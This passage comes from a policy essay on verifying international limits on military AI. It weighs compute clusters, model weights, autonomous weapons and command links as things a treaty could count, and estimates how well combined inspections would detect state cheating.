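2. The other side can see it. Satellites could photograph silos and shipyards.
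3. There are few of them. Analysts can keep track of a thousand silos, but not of a million quadcopters.
4. It takes a long time to build or replace. That gives the other side time to respond, as Nitze's standard requires.
5. Outsiders can estimate the most it could carry. Throw-weight, the weight a missile can send towards its targets, sets an upper limit. SALT II, whose text appears in The American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, banned intercontinental missiles with a greater throw-weight than the heaviest then deployed.

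The first test depends on what the treaty forbids. An invasion needs no AI, so no chip or program can serve as a proxy for it, as launchers did for warheads. The tests make more sense for two narrower acts: an attack no person decided on, and one that software plans faster than any human staff could.

### Why states limited missiles but not satellite weapons

A large object can still fail the second test if nobody can tell what it is for. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) compared 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. They argue that two properties shape the chances of a treaty: how easily outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones, and how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, which they call integration. The wider the use, the more an inspector learns about things the treaty does not cover. A technology falls into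 a "dead zone" when it is widely used and its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. States then need intrusive inspections, but these would reveal too much for states to allow them.

Anti-satellite weapons entered the dead zone in the 1970s. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. In talks on these weapons that began in 1978, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to put the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The Americans refused, but struggled to find a way to prove it was harmless. The talks made little progress, yet the same two governments signed SALT II in June 1979. The contrast is fairly good evidence that the technology mattered, though the two sets of talks also differed in other ways, and Vaynman and Volpe do not claim that technology alone decides the outcome.

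Uranium enrichment has only one of the two problems. The same plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material, but nuclear technology has few other uses, so inspectors who visit the plant learn little about the rest of the country's forces, and states accepted the inspections. Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to have both problems, and suggest that states limit behaviour rather than capabilities. Sealed records of attacks follow that approach and share its drawback, that other states can respond only after the damage is done.

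### Five candidates

The table applies the five tests to things that negotiators might count instead.

| Candidate | Does the forbidden act need it? | Can the other side see it? | Are there few? | Is it slow to build or replace? | Can outsiders estimate its greatest load? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large computing clusters | Only to train the largest models | Yes, but not what they are doing | Fairly few | Slow to build, quick to switch to military work | The amount of computing, but not what it produces |
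| Computing hardware at military sites | No, civilian sites can do the work | Mostly from inside the base | Unclear | No, the work can move elsewhere | As for large clusters |
| Declared model weights | No, another model may do | Only through a hash | No, copies cost almost nothing | No | No |
| Weapons able to fire without a data link | Yes, for attacks out of contact | The weapon if it is large, but not the ability | Only large ones | The weapon is slow, the ability quick | Roughly, from the payload |
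| Links that carry orders to weapons | Yes, for attacks under remote control | Satellites and ground stations, but not every radio | Only the large ones | Satellites are slow, radios quick | For video, but hardly for short orders |

### Counting computers

Large clusters look most like launchers. Baker and colleagues compare AI chips with the other inputs to AI development. Data and algorithms take up very little space, and electricity and water have countless other uses, whereas high-end chips are fairly specialised and fill large buildings. The simplest rule would cap the computing power a state may own, much as SALT I froze the number of launchers. Inspectors would then only have to confirm that there are no hidden clusters, without needing to know what the declared ones are doing.

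Researchers have worked out such ideas in some detail. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, some of which set a threshold for computing power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends following chips through their narrow supply chain instead of searching for secret data centres, because developers can increasingly train a model across many small sites. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that international proposals depend on mechanisms, such as meters inside chips and cryptographic proofs about training, that nobody has yet made good enough for governments to rely on.

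The greater difficulty is that narrow military uses may need only small-scale AI, as Baker and colleagues warn. Suppose State A's planning model runs on eight AI chips, which fit in one server. A treaty that counted only clusters of 1,000 chips or more would miss 100 copies of the model in 100 separate buildings.

Negotiators could lower the threshold, but it would soon cover household equipment. Baker and colleagues calculate that 100 high-end gaming cards have the same computing power as 33 of NVIDIA's H100 chips. By that measure, about 25 gaming cards match State A's server. They would probably run the model less smoothly because they have less memory and slower connections, but a general staff could tolerate that.

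The load test also has problems. Inspectors can multiply chips by hours to find the most computing a cluster could do, but better algorithms achieve more with the same amount. Models can also gain abilities by reasoning for longer, without a new training run. Daley therefore treats training compute as a useful near-term warning sign, not a permanent proxy. Baker and colleagues also doubt that any fixed limit could hold indefinitely. They think oversight of the most advanced models would give governments time to prepare defences before the same abilities spread.

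### Could a treaty limit only military computing?

Fujimoto and Benz propose limiting computing power only for military AI, which would leave civilian research unrestricted. They hypothesize that computing power is more closely related to specific dangers in military AI than in AI generally, and call for experiments on autonomous weapons, tactical decisions and strategic planning to test this.

State A's pipeline gives some reason to doubt the hypothesis. A small nomination model that picks people to attack may be far more dangerous than a large language model that summarises intelligence reports, though it needs a fraction of the computing power. If the experiments confirmed the hypothesis for strategic planning but not for targeting, a limit on computing would cover only part of the pipeline.

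Negotiators would also have to decide which computers count as military. Counting only the hardware on bases would be easier, but State A could move the work to a commercial data centre and connect to it from headquarters. The Pentagon already uses OpenAI's models through the cloud. Counting military work wherever it runs would require finding out what civilian data centres do for all their customers, which no government or company is likely to welcome.

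*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) calls it "structurally impossible" to restrict military AI while permitting civilian AI, because the two are the same technology. It contrasts this with nuclear technology, where civilian reactors use low-enriched uranium and weapons need highly enriched uranium or plutonium. The materials do differ, although the same plant can produce either. Inspectors can measure the enrichment of a uranium sample, but nobody has an equivalent measurement that sorts models into military and civilian ones.

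Telling military AI from civilian AI is not always impossible. *The GPT Dilemma* (2024) agrees that the same data, algorithms and computing power can serve both purposes, but finds that the difficulty of telling them apart varies widely. A model trained on thousands of infrared images of tanks is easier to recognise as military than a general one that drafts plans for both holidays and military strikes. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) claims only that a ban on every military use of AI is probably infeasible.

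### How better monitoring can make agreement harder

Daley argues that improved monitoring could make a computing limit harder to negotiate. Daley's example is an agreement under which the United States and China would have to declare in advance any training run above a certain size. Data centres would keep tamper-evident records, and a joint secretariat would check them.

Records that State A hands over to show the size of a training run may also show State B how fast State A can mobilise its computers, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work. With better analysis software, State B can extract more of this from the same records, including old ones it has kept. State A expects this and hands over less data. State B is then less certain that State A is complying, so it asks for more access, which makes State A more worried about spying.

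Domestic politics can make the problem worse. Daley recalls that opponents of a nuclear test ban pointed to "cavity decoupling", in which a state muffles an explosion by setting it off in a large underground chamber. The method was real, but how practical it was depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, and opponents could choose the assumptions that made cheating look easiest. Opponents of an AI treaty could argue the same way about hidden clusters.

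Daley's argument is about incentives and rests on a few historical cases, so it doesn't show how strong the effect would be. Better equipment has sometimes made inspections less intrusive, as neutron detectors did for missiles in canisters. Daley wants AI monitoring to have a similar property, called "filterability". It would separate the answer about compliance from all other information and let the inspected state check what information left the building. Daley admits it is conjecture whether this would work against a determined state.

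### Counting models, weapons or links

Model weights fail nearly every test. They are easy to copy, which makes them more like a missile's blueprint than its launcher. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, and a connection that carries ten gigabits a second can copy it in under two minutes.

Security measures could make copies of a model's weights scarcer. Baker and colleagues suggest that chips might store the weights encrypted, so that only other monitored chips could decrypt them. Inspectors could then limit where the model runs. This might work for a model that both sides received from a third party, but State A trained its own model and could have kept an unencrypted copy.

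Weapons that can fire without a data link do better on the load test. A drone that explodes on its target can usually destroy only one target, whatever its software, and its payload limits how large that target can be. But inspectors cannot tell by looking at the drone whether it can attack on its own. The category would also include weapons that few people want to ban. CNAS (2021) describes munitions that have been in service for years and can complete an attack on their own once a person has fired them.

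Armed uncrewed aircraft also have too many owners for a simple deal between two states. Altmann counts around 40 countries that have them and around 30 that produce them. Wan, Miars and colleagues conclude in *Trust but Quantify* that agreements among many states tend to have weaker verification, even when the weapons are equally dangerous. They scored the verification provisions of 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100. START I received 59 and New START 57, while the Biological Weapons Convention, which has many members and no inspection system, received 19. The scores come from a two-day workshop and depend on how the team weighted each provision, but the gap is wide.

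The last candidate is the links that carry orders to weapons. An uncrewed weapon either acts on orders from a link or acts without one, so counting both the links and the weapons that do not need them under a treaty would cover every uncrewed attack. Satellites and large ground stations are visible, expensive and slow to replace, unlike handheld radios and spools of optical fibre.

A limit on links could also give State A a reason to automate its weapons. If a ground station can carry 600 megabits a second, and a pilot needs six megabits a second of video to fly a drone, the station can support at most 100 piloted drones at once. But it could send thousands of short orders every second to drones that find their own targets. Limiting the station's capacity would therefore restrict the weapons under close human control and hardly affect the autonomous ones.

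### Once autonomous, always autonomous

Under SALT II's rule of "once MIRVed, all MIRVed", if one launcher merely contained a MIRVed missile, every launcher of its type counted as MIRVed, according to the treaty wording that Law Insider reproduces.

Negotiators could write a similar rule for autonomy. Once anyone has shown that one weapon of a type can select and engage a target without a person's command, every weapon of that type would count as autonomous. This rule is only an illustration, and nobody appears to have proposed it.

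Suppose State A has 2,000 drones of one type and installs a targeting program on 50 of them. State B jams the link to one of the 50 and films it as it finds and attacks a new target. All 2,000 drones now count as carrying the program, so State B no longer has to search each one for software that State A could delete before the inspection. State A also gains nothing by hiding which drones carry it.

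The count is 40 times too high, though, and it gives State A a reason to install the program on the other 1,950, just as strict counting gave nuclear states a reason to fill every missile with warheads. State A would also find it hard to build a visibly different version for human pilots, because they need much the same camera.

The rule would also apply to older weapons. SIPRI's *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), a survey by a Stockholm research institute, covers ships' Phalanx guns, Patriot air defence batteries, the Arena system that protects tanks from incoming projectiles and the Super aEgis II sentry gun. These weapons have automatic modes, and navies in particular would not give theirs up.

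START I used a cutoff date to leave some weapons out. Its definition of an air-launched cruise missile covered any type if at least one missile of that type had been test-flown from an aircraft, or deployed on a bomber, after 31 December 1986. According to an explanation published by the Federation of American Scientists, American negotiators chose that date to avoid counting the Tomahawk, a missile launched from ships and submarines. A date alone would not exempt Phalanx, because it would count again the next time a crew fired it in automatic mode. Negotiators would have to exempt weapons by name or by function, such as defence against incoming missiles, and then argue about each new model.

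The word "shown" would also cause disputes, because a drone that attacks by itself can look exactly like one with a pilot. Lawfare recounts that a United Nations report of March 2021 said a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had hunted down retreating soldiers in Libya. The head of Turkey's defence industry agency denied that anyone had used the drone that way, but acknowledged that Turkish platforms could field the technology. A rule that required proof of an actual attack might therefore not cover the Kargu-2. Accepting an official's admission as proof instead would lead officials to stop making admissions.

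### What the rule would miss

Under SALT I, a state could multiply its warheads without adding a launcher. Better software could similarly let a state destroy more targets without adding a drone. Suppose State A has 1,000 drones that already count as autonomous, and their program finds and hits a target on one flight in ten. If each drone flies once, they can destroy about 100 targets. An update raises the rate to six in ten, and the same drones can now destroy about 600. State B still counts 1,000 drones, and each carries the same explosive as before.

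Autonomy can also spread from one type to another. A drone that has never attacked alone can receive a targeting program by radio, whereas a MIRV bus has to be physically installed on a single-warhead missile. State A could test the program on one type, accept that the rule counts this type, and keep a copy ready for five others. If the rule counted every type able to run the program, it would cover almost anything with a camera and a processor, including many civilian drones.

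Another weakness of fixed rules is that even the weapon's owner may find its behaviour hard to understand. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that governments designed their existing rules for simpler autonomous weapons, not for modern AI, whose decisions are hard to interpret. Observers who saw a drone attack in clear weather would know that it can act alone, but would learn little about what it attacks in fog.

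State A's automatic approval setting would escape the rule altogether, because a drone that obeys the fire-control software has not chosen its own target.

The blunt solution is to count every armed uncrewed vehicle and ignore the software. ICRAC (2018), the committee of scholars for which Gubrud and Altmann wrote, judged that a complete ban on such vehicles would be straightforward to verify through visits to military sites and other monitoring. That is probably right for large vehicles, but a ban would require dozens of countries to give up weapons they already own and use.

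### What three checks are worth together

Since no single proxy passes every test, a treaty would probably combine several checks. Suppose three independent checks would detect a violation with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. The chance that all three miss it is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 0.21. Together they would detect it 79% of the time, compared with 50% for the best check alone.

This works only if all three checks look for the same violation. If one covers the planning model, another the drones and the third the fire-control software, State A will cheat where detection is least likely, and its risk of being caught is 30%.

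The checks also have to fail for different reasons. Suppose inspectors hash the code on State A's registered drones, test the release gate and download data from the glass box that records each launch. All three checks would miss an attack by an unregistered drone because they only examine registered ones, so the chance of detection would fall from 79% to zero. If State B thinks there is a 40% chance that State A would cheat this way, the overall chance of detection is 0.6 × 0.79, or about 47%.

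State B could add a fourth check. Another examination of registered drones that detects violations half the time would raise the total chance of detection to about 54%. A weaker check that detects violations only 30% of the time, such as State B's own radar, would raise it to about 63% because it also works on unregistered drones.

If the check with a probability of 0.5 consists of records that State A opens eight months later, it comes too late to give a warning. The other two checks have a combined probability of 1 − 0.6 × 0.7, or 58%.

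More checks also produce more false alarms. If each of three independent checks produces a false alarm about State A in 5% of years, State B will get at least one in about 14% of years. State B therefore needs a response short of ending the treaty. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification, then moving to a focused investigation and then to more intrusive inspection, with a temporary shutdown of computing clusters as an emergency measure.

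### Which checks are plausibly independent?

One way to judge a combination is to look for a single bypass that would defeat every check in it.

| Checks combined | A bypass that could defeat all of them | Plausibly independent? |
|---|---|---|
| Hash, test questions and interpretability on the declared planning model | A second, undeclared model | No |
| Code hash, gate test and glass box on registered drones | An unregistered drone | No |
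| Security features in AI chips, network taps and power sensors | Training spread over thousands of consumer devices | Not against this bypass |
| Monitoring of AI chips and interviews with staff | A small, loyal team with a few chips | For large projects, but much less for small ones |
| Sealed attack records, site inspections and State B's intelligence | No obvious single one | Fairly |

The top two combinations fail because every check in them starts from something State A has declared. They can still catch a careless cheat or a violation that State A declares honestly.

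The middle rows draw on the six layers of verification that Baker and colleagues describe as largely independent. Three are technical and rely on the chips or on devices attached to them. The other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. These three can expose a state that tampers with the technical layers, because it needs people to do the tampering. Changing a chip's design, for instance, normally requires several approvals and leaves a paper trail.

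A violation is more likely to be reported when more people know about it. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4. If each had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be about 94%. For a team of ten, it would be just under 10%. Both figures are probably too high, because colleagues influence one another and security services watch them, but the difference shows why violations are harder to detect in small military projects. As AI takes over more of the engineering, even large projects will need fewer people who could report a violation.

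Fewer layers of protection therefore work against small projects. Of the six, only the security features in chips and the network taps might still work against State A's planning model, and inspectors would need them on the eight chips that run it.

The last combination in the table is close to Gubrud's proposal for autonomous weapons, which combined proof of human control for each attack, routine inspections where states develop, build and store the weapons, and national intelligence. State A supplies the records and chooses what to declare to the inspectors, but it does not control State B's satellites, radars or informants, and it cannot know which of its attacks State B observed. If State B can ask for the record of any attack it tracked on its own radar, State A has to keep every record accurate or risk forging one that State B can check.
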